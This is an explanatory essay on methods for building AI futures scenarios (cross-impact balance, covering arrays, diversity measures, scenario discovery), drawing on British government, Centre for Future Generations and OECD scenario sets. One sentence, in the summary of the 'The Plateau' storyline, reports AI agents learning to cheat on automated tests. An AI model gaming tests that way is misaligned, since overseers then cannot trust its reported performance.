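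Experts then voted on the 13 combinations to help GO-Science choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer any of the 1,287 possible sets of five. A vote can bring in people's knowledge of what policymakers need. But if everyone votes for individual favourites, the winners may be similar, so someone also has to check how much the chosen scenarios differ.

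GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign worlds, because its scenarios assume no new action by the British government and most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require such action. Officials could then test their policies against difficult conditions. The 2026 edition added a scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

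### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre for Future Generations tested pairs and triples of outcomes. It removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and published four of these exclusions.

| Excluded combination | The centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research and development (R&D), and no scalable alignment method | Misalignment is a smaller risk when AI systems are less capable |
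| No automated AI R&D, and an escalating rivalry between the United States and China | Governments would probably not race without the rapid gains from automated R&D |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both be true while companies lead AI development |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy |

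The first two exclusions leave five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry. If R&D is automated, neither exclusion applies, so all four combinations of alignment and rivalry remain. If it isn't, only one remains, in which an alignment method exists and the rivalry does not escalate. The exclusion about the front-runner removes one of the eight combinations of its three parameters, and the one about open-weight models removes one of four. The remaining parameter, economically useful agents, does not appear in any exclusion.

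512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The four exclusions remove 302 combinations, or 59% of the total, but not all of these are impossible. The exclusions about rivalry and the front-runner alone would have left 336 combinations. The centre used the other two to remove a further 126 that it thought mattered less to its readers. A company that wants to build harmless products from open-weight models might find some of those 126 the most useful.

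The exclusion about alignment also means that a scalable alignment method exists in every remaining world without automated R&D. This makes slow progress seem to guarantee that researchers will solve alignment, when the centre only meant that the question would be less urgent. The centre could have avoided this by merging the two alignment outcomes in those worlds and marking alignment as "not important here", which would have left the same number of combinations.

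The centre's wording and notation for open-weight models seem to conflict. The wording excludes scenarios with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. The guardrails parameter equals 1 when guardrails are good enough to prevent such misuse, so the notation should exclude open-weight models = 1 with guardrails = 1. But the centre writes guardrails = 0, which describes the worlds it wanted to keep. The wording is probably right, since one of the published storylines, "Decentralised Mayhem", is about the misuse of an open-weight model. Both versions leave 210 combinations, but anyone who copied the notation into a program would delete the wrong ones. The parameter's definition adds to the confusion because it covers guardrails in closed models and biological design tools, which could work perfectly while criminals misuse an open model.

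The centre gives two conflicting definitions of a narrow lead, and the exclusion about the front-runner depends on which one applies. If a narrow lead is less than a year, an American developer that is a year ahead of everyone cannot have a narrow lead over China. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, the two outcomes would be compatible, because the United States would have no lead, which counts as less than a year. The exclusion therefore also removes worlds in which China is clearly ahead and no multilateral agreement exists. If a narrow lead is instead at least a year, an American front-runner would meet both conditions, and there would be no contradiction.

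The exclusion about rivalry is a judgement about how governments behave. The centre counts the rivalry as escalating if both governments have launched large projects to win the AI race, for instance with investments of more than $10 billion. The governments might do this because they expect AI to automate research, even if it never does. Such a world seems less likely than one in which automated R&D starts the race, but it is possible.

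### Cross-impact balance

In morphological analysis, a pair of outcomes is either allowed or not. Cross-impact balance (CIB), which Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, instead scores how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others. A team can take these scores from published research, expert consultations or its own estimates based on experience, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

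The matrix below is a made-up example with three drivers for 2030: the pace of AI progress (fast or slow), adoption (wide or limited) and the rules for AI (strict or light). Each score is the effect of the outcome in the row on the outcome in the column, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

| | Fast | Slow | Wide | Limited | Strict | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | – | – | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
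| **Slow progress** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Wide adoption** | +2 | −2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| **Limited adoption** | −2 | +2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Strict rules** | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |
| **Light rules** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

For example, wide adoption promotes fast progress (+2) because sales pay for research. It also promotes strict rules (+2) because more people experience AI failures and demand protection. An outcome's scores across the alternatives of another driver add up to zero, since anything that makes strict rules more likely makes light rules less likely.

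To check a scenario, the team adds up the scores each possible outcome gets from the outcomes chosen for the other drivers. For example, a boom scenario might combine fast progress, wide adoption and light rules. Fast progress gets +2 from wide adoption and +1 from light rules, a total of +3, while slow progress gets −3. Wide adoption gets +3 from fast progress and +1 from light rules, a total of +4, which also beats its alternative. But light rules get −1 from fast progress and −2 from wide adoption, a total of −3, while strict rules get +3. The scenario fails because strict rules score higher than light rules when progress is fast and adoption is wide.

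If the team changes the rules to strict, fast progress gets +2 − 1 = +1, wide adoption gets +3 − 2 = +1 and strict rules get +1 + 2 = +3. Each chosen outcome now has the highest total for its driver, so the scenario is consistent. The totals for all eight scenarios are:

| Progress | Adoption | Rules | Totals for the chosen outcomes | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wide | Strict | +1, +1, +3 | Yes |
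| Fast | Wide | Light | +3, +4, −3 | No |
| Fast | Limited | Strict | −3, −1, −1 | No |
| Fast | Limited | Light | −1, −4, +1 | No |
| Slow | Wide | Strict | −1, −4, +1 | No |
| Slow | Wide | Light | −3, −1, −1 | No |
| Slow | Limited | Strict | +3, +4, −3 | No |
| Slow | Limited | Light | +1, +1, +3 | Yes |

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a paper that has not been through peer review and in which a language model plays the experts who fill in the matrix, state the rule formally. Let zᵢ be the chosen outcome of driver i, and let C(zᵢ → l) be its score for outcome l of driver j. The total for l is

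θ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every driver i except j.

A scenario is consistent if, for every driver j, the chosen outcome zⱼ satisfies θ(zⱼ) ≥ θ(l) for each of that driver's outcomes l. A chosen outcome may tie with an alternative.

Pairwise deletion could have given different results. Strict rules hinder wide adoption, so a team using morphological analysis might have judged the two incompatible and deleted the first scenario in the table. CIB keeps it because fast progress promotes adoption more strongly than the rules hinder it. A pairwise check would also have kept the boom unless the team had judged light rules incompatible with fast progress or wide adoption.

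The results can depend on a single score. If the team decides that better AI systems speed up adoption less than it first thought, it might change the effect of fast progress from ±3 to ±1. Wide adoption would then get +1 − 2 = −1 in the fast, wide and strict scenario, so that scenario would fail. The only consistent scenario would have slow progress, limited adoption and light rules. If the team published only that scenario, readers might think it had shown that fast progress was impossible, even though it had only changed one score.

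The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used CIB for a much larger model. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 with 11 drivers, including the economy, conflict, energy and the rollout of information technology. Each driver has three to five possible outcomes, giving 45 outcomes and 4.05 million combinations. The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how these outcomes affect one another. Only 11 combinations were fully consistent. Nine were similar futures of poverty, authoritarianism and violence, grouped as "Illiberal Decline". Another, "Mad Max", was a general collapse. The last, the "Hope attractor", was a much better world with strong democracy and continued innovation.

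The scores in this model are harder to interpret than those in the small example. A larger score means the team was more *confident* in an effect, not that the effect was stronger. The model adds up the scores, so a small effect that everyone is sure of can outweigh a large one that is less certain. A zero can mean that an outcome has no effect, that its effects cancel out, or that the team didn't know.

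Homer-Dixon and colleagues consider the consistent scenarios to be the world's most probable futures. They also work out where each inconsistent combination leads by changing its outcomes step by step until it becomes consistent. In the small example, the boom turns into the fast, wide and strict scenario after one step. In the Cascade Institute's model, more than three million combinations lead to Illiberal Decline, about half a million to Mad Max and about ten thousand to the Hope attractor.

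These numbers are not probabilities, because they depend on how finely the team divides each driver. If the team in the small example split "wide adoption" into wide use by firms and wide use by the public, it could double the number of combinations that lead to the fast scenario without learning anything new. Weimer-Jehle himself says one limitation of CIB is that it studies people's mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

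### Writing dated stories

The Centre for Future Generations still had far too many combinations to write up after its four exclusions, so it grouped similar ones into families. One family covered a growing conflict between the United States and China. Its typical scenario had automated AI R&D, a narrow American lead and no international treaty. Of the 210 combinations, 12 fit this description and also have the rivalry escalating. They differ only in whether useful agents, an alignment method, powerful open-weight models and effective guardrails exist.

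The centre wrote a separate scenario only if such differences would change what a policymaker should do. This produced ten initial storylines, the most it thought readers could manage. After feedback from a group of 20 experts, it published five scenarios: "The Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-Off". The centre acknowledges losing some nuanced variations. For a reader worried about losing control of AI, the most important difference among the 12 combinations in the conflict family might be whether an alignment method exists.

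Ross and Ross caution that consistency in the CIB sense does not guarantee a coherent narrative. The CIB check shows that the outcomes can coexist at the target date, but not how the world could reach them from today. In the fast, wide and strict scenario, for example, the order of events matters. If strict rules arrived in 2027, before many firms used AI, low sales might slow research and that scenario might never happen. An author could instead have adoption spread until 2029, when a serious accident leads to strict rules.

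The centre drafted its storylines year by year, partly because AI can change a lot in a single year. It also explained why important things did *not* happen, such as why a scenario had no powerful open-weight models. Where several scenarios developed in the same way at first, the centre gave them the same opening and separated them at a particular event.

In "The Plateau," for example, developers run short of good training data in 2025 and 2026, their AI agents learn to cheat on automated tests, and an economic downturn makes investors cautious. At the start of 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt with a training run that uses five times as much computation as any earlier public model, and the result determines which of the two endings follows.

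In "A Bright Winter", the new system is only slightly better. AI stocks fall, many start-ups close, and the surviving companies concentrate on useful products. By 2029 AI is cheap, widely available and fairly ordinary. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the training run succeeds, and four months later a competitor releases a similar open-weight model with safeguards against misuse. A research collective removes the safeguards in December 2027, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack retailers, transport networks and local governments. By mid-2028, the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open release of large models.

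The two endings have different outcomes for several drivers, so they are two scenarios with a shared opening. The dates make the causal claims easier to challenge. A reader can ask whether a competitor could catch up in four months, or whether governments could agree on a ban so soon after the attacks.

Numerical estimates can also help check whether a storyline is consistent. The centre estimated the largest training run for each year of each scenario. In "The Plateau", computation initially grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, then more slowly. FrontierAI's final run is five times larger than that of any public model, which fits this projection only if companies had already trained much larger models without releasing them. No such models appear in the storyline, so either the story or the growth rate may need adjusting.

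### Possible futures that the checks delete

Consistency checks may remove the futures that planners most need to consider. A team judges whether outcomes fit together using its current beliefs, but surprises often happen because those beliefs were wrong. In the CIB example, fast progress with limited adoption fails the check under both strict and light rules. Yet the Government Office for Science accepts that high capability and low adoption could occur together.

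CIB is also biased towards stable worlds, because each outcome in a consistent scenario has to be the one that the others support most. But the world might still be changing in 2030. If AI systems improve quickly in 2029 but most firms need three years to reorganise their work, fast progress and limited adoption would exist together in 2030, even if the combination could not last. Ross and Ross acknowledge that current versions of the method do not model sudden breaks in how the system works.

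In its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and remain rivals for years without fighting, so the centre wrote an ending for each possibility. It also added an ending to its "Take-Off" scenario after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

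Defenders of formal checks can reply that authors who rely on intuition also leave out surprising futures, usually without recording that they did. With a published matrix, critics can at least find the judgement they disagree with and change it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues plan to release theirs with a justification for every score, so that others can enter their own. Ross and Ross vary the scores at random, with larger changes where the experts were less confident, and check how often a scenario remains consistent. This can reveal scenarios that depend on one doubtful number, but it can't reveal a cause that everyone has left out.

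A team can also introduce a surprise deliberately by fixing one outcome from outside and recalculating the rest. Weimer-Jehle's book covers these surprise-driven scenarios as part of intervention analysis. In the example, if a court strikes down the AI laws, the rules stay light whatever else happens. The team no longer has to check the rules for consistency, so the boom with fast progress and wide adoption becomes consistent.

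Fast progress with limited adoption needs more explanation. Suppose insurers refuse to cover mistakes made by AI, which keeps adoption limited. Under light rules, fast progress still gets −2 + 1 = −1, because low sales leave less money for research. But if governments pay for much of the research, the team could change the effect of limited adoption on fast progress from −2 to −1 and its effect on slow progress from +2 to +1. Fast and slow progress would then tie at zero. The scenario would pass, but its author would have to explain both the insurers' refusal and the government funding in the storyline.

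This reply works well for scenarios meant to help people prepare. A team can delete true contradictions, list the combinations it considers merely implausible, and bring back one or two of them with a storyline that explains the surprise. In a forecast, leaving out a combination amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is a much stronger claim. The centre's four exclusions remove 302 combinations. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true, there would be about a 30% chance that the future was one of them.

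## Spreading the most uncertain drivers across the scenarios

Every scenario in a set can be internally consistent even when the set varies only one thing. Suppose a team writes a slow, a medium and a fast scenario for AI. Capability, adoption and job losses are all low in the first, moderate in the second and high in the third. Each scenario makes sense, because capable systems attract users and heavy use eliminates jobs. But because the three variables always move together, none of the scenarios helps a minister plan for AI that is very capable but used by few firms.

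Consistency checks can even encourage this. In the cross-impact example, the two consistent scenarios differed on all three drivers, so fast progress appeared only with wide adoption. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) reports that most authors want scenarios to be consistent and also to span different futures instead of being "variations of the same theme". A set's *spread* is how fully it varies its drivers and the combinations of their outcomes.

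Readers of a set with a low, a medium and a high scenario may also be tempted to treat the medium one as the forecast. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on fictional scenarios in security policy, that decision-makers often anchor on one scenario even when they have several. They don't say which one people choose, but the medium scenario looks a lot like the median case that the set was supposed to replace.

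### Three drivers in four scenarios

With three drivers, a team can avoid both problems by writing four scenarios in this pattern:

| | Capability | Adoption | Cooperation | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Progress slows and few firms rely on AI, but governments still fight over chips. |
| 2 | Low | High | High | Modest, dependable AI is everywhere, under shared standards. |
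| 3 | High | Low | High | Governments agree on strict limits, so very capable systems get little use. |
| 4 | High | High | Low | Rival blocs put very capable systems into everything. |

The first two driver columns form an ordinary two-driver grid of four scenarios. In the third column, cooperation is high when exactly one of the other two drivers is high, so the team gets a third driver without writing more scenarios. Any two of the three columns contain each high–low combination exactly once. Any two scenarios differ on exactly two drivers, and none of the scenarios is the medium one.

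The pattern also helps explain why a plan fails. If it works in scenarios 2 and 3 but not in 1 and 4, poor cooperation is the most obvious explanation, but 1 and 4 are also the scenarios in which capability and adoption are at the same level. The team has to reread the storylines to see which explanation makes sense.

Four scenarios can show only half of the eight combinations of three drivers. This set has no world in which all three are high. The other four combinations (all high, or exactly one high) are equally balanced, so a team can choose the half with the worlds it most needs to think about.

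### Six scenarios for up to ten drivers

A *covering array* is a table in which every pair of columns shows every combination of outcomes. Software testers use these tables to find settings that fail together. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a printing system with two operating systems, two browsers, two kinds of network and two times of day. There are sixteen possible configurations, but five tests cover every pair of settings. For four drivers that can each be low or high, the same table gives one scenario with all four low and four scenarios that each have a different driver low and the other three high.

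Mathematicians know exactly how many rows such a table needs when each column has two values. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, credit the result to Katona and, independently, to Kleitman and Spencer. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, a page of software documentation, date both papers to 1973. For k drivers, the minimum is the smallest number of scenarios n for which

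k ≤ C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up.

| Scenarios | Largest number of drivers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | C(3, 2) |
| 5 | 4 | C(4, 3) |
| 6 | 10 | C(5, 3) |
| 7 | 15 | C(6, 4) |

A fifth scenario therefore makes room for only one more driver, while a sixth makes room for another six. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to build the tables. In a table with six scenarios, every driver is low in the first scenario and high in three of the other five, with a different three for each driver. Any two drivers are then both low in the first scenario. They are both high at least once, because any two groups of three chosen from five scenarios must overlap. And since the two groups are different but equally large, each driver is also high at least once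 while the other is low.

Lawrence and colleagues note that swapping the two values throughout a column of a covering array leaves the array valid. A team can therefore swap any driver's high and low statements in every row until the scenarios make better stories, which means the first scenario doesn't have to set every driver low.

Showing all the combinations of *three* drivers at a time takes many more scenarios: eight for four drivers, ten for five and twelve for six. Covering every trio matters if the danger comes from a particular one, such as very capable, widely available and insecure AI. Sarkar and Colbourn cite research on real software in which testing all pairs would detect 70% of faults and testing all trios 90%. Government policies may fail in more complicated ways than software, so a ministry can't use these figures to estimate how much it would miss. Adding a medium statement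 also requires more scenarios. Two drivers with three outcomes each have nine combinations, so a set would need at least nine scenarios to show them all.

### Which combinations the British scenarios show

The Government Office for Science has six drivers and five scenarios in its June 2026 set. These are the scores in the scenarios' headings, from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
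|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six drivers form 15 pairs, and each pair has four high–low combinations, for a total of 60. Five scenarios can include at most 57 of them. If values of 1 and 2 count as low, 4 and 5 as high, and 3 as neither, the office's set includes 34, and no pair of drivers appears in all four combinations.

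| Pair of drivers | Missing combinations, in the same order |
|---|---|
| Capability, access | low–low, high–high |
| Capability, security | high–high |
| Capability, adoption | low–high, high–low |
| Capability, displacement | low–high, high–low |
| Capability, cooperation | low–high, high–high |
| Access, security | high–high |
| Access, adoption | low–low, high–low, high–high |
| Access, displacement | low–low, high–low, high–high |
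| Access, cooperation | low–high, high–high |
| Security, adoption | low–low |
| Security, displacement | low–low |
| Security, cooperation | low–high |
| Adoption, displacement | low–high |
| Adoption, cooperation | low–low, low–high |
| Displacement, cooperation | low–low, high–high |

The count depends a lot on the middle scores. Seven of the thirty scores are 3s, and if the office had moved each to the more useful end of its scale, the set could have shown 55 combinations. The heading and the annex also give different scores for access in "Slow Burn", and with the annex's 2 instead of the heading's 3, the set shows 37.

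No scenario combines high capability with low adoption, whether a score of 3 counts as high or low, because every scenario with a capability score of at least 3 has an adoption score of 4 or 5. This follows from the office's general assumption that more capable systems will be used more widely because they are more reliable. The office says there could be exceptions, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

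This admission is candid, but it gives officials no such world to test a policy against. The office has the material for a storyline. It cites evidence from the AI company Anthropic that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do, and a study in which 90% of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated more highly. It also expects existing laws to limit how far autonomous systems can replace workers.

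The gap affected the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the scenarios to examine how deeply the health system would integrate AI. Those three have adoption scores of 4, 5 and 4, so unless the department varied adoption in its own versions, it never tested a health service that has access to excellent AI but barely uses it.

High capability also appears in only one scenario, "Take-Off", where the other five drivers are near one end of their scales too. Someone preparing for AI that surpasses experts therefore gets a single version of that future and can't tell which of its problems come from the capability itself.

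The scenarios are spread better in the middle of the set's capability scale. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its current pace, but the first scores 5 on cooperation and 2 on displacement, while the second scores 1 and 4. A reader who thinks steady progress is most likely still has to consider two very different worlds.

### Which gaps are defensible

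Leaving out a combination is a fault only if that combination could happen. According to the office's glossary, drivers should be independent, and if they were, none of the 26 missing combinations could be excused as inconsistent. But an annex to the same report describes how each driver tends to affect the others, so readers can compare the missing combinations with the office's own reasoning.

The lack of a scenario with low adoption and high displacement is the easiest gap to defend, since AI can hardly replace workers on a large scale if employers don't use it. The office raised adoption from 3 to 5 when it revised the forerunner of "Transformation Economy", because that much displacement would require many firms to use AI. According to the annex, though, uneven adoption could still displace many people, for example if a few very large employers automated heavily. Low capability with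 high displacement is also unlikely, although "Open Frontier" scores 3 on displacement with the lowest capability score.

The set has no scenario that combines high capability with wide access, and the case for leaving this one out is weaker. The office expects very capable systems to come from companies with vast resources, which would then control who can use them. But it also reports that open-weight models have been catching up during a period of rapid progress, and now match closed models after about three months. A world in which anyone can download a system that surpasses experts would alarm a police force or a health agency.

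Some of the missing combinations can't have been left out for being inconsistent, because the annex predicts them. It says that accessible open-weight models would probably broaden adoption, but no scenario scores high on both. It also says that people will trust insecure systems less and give them less autonomy, which would limit displacement, but no scenario combines low security with low adoption or low displacement.

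Whether a scenario should pair high capability with high safety is a matter of judgement. The office argues that safety work tends to lag behind capability. It lowered the safety score of the scenario that became "Take-Off" from 4 to 1, partly to absorb themes from an overlapping scenario.

The office presents the set as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. But adding one more scenario could fill 11 of the 26 gaps, the most any single addition could fill. In this scenario, AI that surpasses experts is widely available and hard to control. After a series of accidents and crimes, firms and the public pull back from using it, so few workers lose their jobs, and governments agree on common standards. The annex has some support for each of these links. For example, it notes that poor security could push countries to cooperate.

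If the office started again with six scenarios, it could show every combination except low adoption with high displacement:

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B | High | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| C | Low | High | High | High | High | Low |
| D | High | High | High | High | Low | Low |
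| E | High | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| F | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | High |

This set contains three different worlds with very capable AI, and E is the scenario just described. Spreading the drivers this way makes some rows awkward to write. In C, AI replaces workers on a large scale even though it still has trouble with open-ended work. The storyline could explain this by having employers split jobs into routine tasks that cheap open models can do. If the team can't find a convincing explanation for a row, it should drop the row and accept the gaps that leaves.

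### Measuring distance

Covering arrays work best when each driver has only a high and a low outcome. For drivers with more outcomes, a team can measure how far apart two scenarios are, for example by adding up the differences between their scores. On the office's scale, the greatest possible distance is 24. "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" are 17 apart, while "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" are the closest pair in the set, at 8.

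Henrik Carlsen and his co-authors developed a method of this kind, called Scenario Diversity Analysis. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, 2016) applied it to the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios and found that they could have been more diverse. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) gives the distances between the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which climate researchers use to describe how societies might develop until 2100. SSP1 and SSP3 are the farthest apart, at 5.6, and SSP2 and SSP4 are the closest, at 2.2. SSP2, the "middle of the road" pathway, is on average the closest to the others.

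Carlsen distinguishes narrow, unbalanced and diverse sets. The scenarios in a narrow set are bunched together, while those in an unbalanced set leave part of the range of possible futures empty. A team that checks only the average distance between scenarios can overlook an unbalanced set. Suppose a set has four scenarios and two drivers, with both drivers low in two scenarios and both high in the other two. If each driver that differs between two scenarios adds 1 to the distance between them, the six distances add up to 8. They also add up to 8 for a set that contains each of the four combinations of low and high once. A team should therefore check the smallest distance too, which is 0 in the first set and 1 in the second.

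Once a team can score a whole set, a computer can choose one. The Centre for Future Generations had 210 combinations left after its exclusions, which could form about 3.2 billion different sets of five. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation method to search for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. A team can also look for variety in how the storylines end instead of in their drivers, as Polyscene does.

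The result depends on how the team defines its drivers. If the office had split capability into two drivers, speed of progress and autonomy, and given both the same scores, every difference in capability would count twice. The distance between "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" would grow from 8 to 10, while "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" would stay 9 apart and become the closest pair. A team that wanted to drop a redundant scenario would look at a different pair, although the futures themselves had not changed. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a method designed to handle this problem by searching for sets that remain diverse despite uncertainty about how to frame the drivers and which combinations participants would consider different. The agricultural research network CGIAR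 and its partners have used Lord and colleagues' software for regional scenarios on food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

A team can also count a driver twice on purpose. If it is much less certain about capability than about cooperation, it can give capability a larger weight so that its scenarios differ more on that driver. With a covering array, it would put the three or four most uncertain drivers into the table and use the consistency check to set the rest.

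*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* describes a method that also considers how the drivers move together. It treats the drivers as a joint normal distribution and picks scenarios along its *principal components*, the directions in which the drivers jointly vary most. For example, if capability and adoption are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.8, the first component runs from both low to both high. The second runs from high capability with low adoption to low capability with high adoption, and the spread along it is only a third as large. The method would still produce a scenario in which capability gets ahead of adoption, but a less extreme one than a covering array would. However, a team that used only the first component would be back to a slow and a fast version of the same story.

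### Starting from a plan that might fail

Even a diverse set of scenarios can miss the conditions that matter to a particular plan. *Scenario discovery* starts with the plan instead. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different values for the drivers and mark the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple rule that describes those runs, and the rule becomes the basis of a scenario. Steinmann (2024) explains that this explicitly links the drivers entered into a model to the futures it produces.

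For example, a ministry plans retraining places for one million workers by 2030. Ten million people have jobs that AI could affect. In the ministry's simple model, the number of displaced workers is ten million times the share of firms that use AI, times the share of these jobs that such firms cut. The analysts vary the first share between 35% and 80% and the second between 5% and 30%, with all values equally likely. The plan fails in about 47% of the runs. They then compare two rules for describing the failures:

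| Rule | Share of all failures that fit the rule | Share of runs fitting the rule in which the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of firms use AI and cut more than 18% of the jobs | 68% | 99% |
| More than 45% of firms use AI and cut more than 15% of the jobs | 87% | 87% |

The first rule makes a clearer scenario, while the second leaves out fewer failures. With either one, the ministry learns that its plan can fail at values well inside both ranges, which it would not learn from a set of extremes. The plan would obviously fail if 80% of firms used AI and cut 30% of the jobs, because 2.4 million workers would need a place. But it also fails when half of firms use AI and cut just over a fifth of the jobs.

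The 47% depends on the ranges the analysts chose and on their treating every value as equally likely, so it isn't the probability of failure. The method also needs a model, which would be much harder to build for international cooperation than for retraining places. The rule applies to only one plan, and a defence ministry would find different conditions. Scenario discovery is therefore a poor way to write a shared set of scenarios for a whole government, though it is a good way for a department to add to one.

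In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) look for scenarios that both expose a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another. This matters when a plan can fail in several ways. The retraining scheme might also collapse if almost nobody lost a job and the treasury cancelled its funding, and ten scenarios about mass layoffs would not reveal that.

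Scenarios chosen this way can also improve the search for a plan. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) worked with a method originally used to find the best strategies in a single reference scenario. This can exclude strategies that do slightly worse in that scenario but better in others. When they searched across several scenarios, chosen for their policy relevance and diversity, they found more robust strategies and a wider choice of trade-offs.

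### How many scenarios, and how much space for each

Larger sets leave fewer gaps, but their scenarios tend to be more alike. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian et al., 2024) found this trade-off in an assessment of six sets, although they did relatively well on diversity overall. Set size is also limited by how much people will read, because a balanced set loses coverage when they skip a scenario. Someone who skips one of the four scenarios in the three-driver table sees only nine of the twelve pairwise combinations.

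For a general audience, four scenarios that balance three drivers, or five that balance four, therefore seem sensible. A sixth is worth adding if the team has five or more very uncertain drivers. Another option is to give each scenario two endings. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does this with five scenarios, so readers see ten outcomes but have only five openings to remember. In "Big AI", for instance, a few companies dominate in both endings. One ending is about what happens to workers when AI agents drive economic growth, and the other is about what happens when governments can no longer challenge the companies.

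A balanced set also gives unlikely combinations as much space as likely ones. If capability and adoption follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, they fall on the same side of their medians about 80% of the time. The two mixed cases each have a probability of only about 10%, but together they take up half of a four-scenario set. That can be worthwhile when a team is preparing rather than forecasting, because the mixed cases may need quite different plans.

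Readers may also infer probabilities that nobody intended. Montgomery and Nelson point out that people tend to find a story more likely as it becomes more detailed, although each added event can only make it less likely. They also repeat Nancy Kanwisher's example that in 1960, 90% of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely event. Kanwisher argues that planning for such attacks led to weapons being put on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

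A team can reduce this risk by writing a one-page sketch of an unlikely combination instead of a full storyline. It should also check whether a policy written for that combination would do harm in the more likely ones.

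## Scenarios defined by the pace of AI progress, and their probabilities

A team can define slow, medium and fast scenarios only by what AI systems can do and leave open who uses them, so adoption and job losses don't have to rise in step with capability. The scenarios then differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. They can cover the whole range from no progress to very fast progress, so forecasters can give each one a probability and estimate what the economy would look like if it happened.

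### The OECD's four classes

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four classes of scenario. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and defines the classes with nine OECD indicators of AI ability: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each.

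| Class | AI systems in 2030 | Problem solving | Physical manipulation | Length of software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025, and still in need of detailed prompting and review | 2 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-defined computer tasks | 3 | 2 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks, if these are purely digital | 4 | 3 | 24 days |
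| Progress Accelerates | As good as humans or better at cognitive tasks, though most robots still lag behind people | 5 | 4 | Over a month |

The last column shows how long a human expert would need for tasks that AI systems complete in at least half of attempts. In 2025 this length was doubling about every seven months. "Progress Continues" extends that trend to mid-2030. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer, which reduces the result from 24 days to two. In "Progress Stalls" the length doubles only once more. METR, the research group whose measurements the OECD extrapolated, estimated in May 2026 that a leading system could already handle software tasks of at least 16 hours. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the table shows.

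The four classes assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each class in case they don't. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory and learning lag behind, and in "Digital-Only AI" robots barely improve. The variants bring in a second driver, the mix of abilities, without doubling the number of main scenarios.

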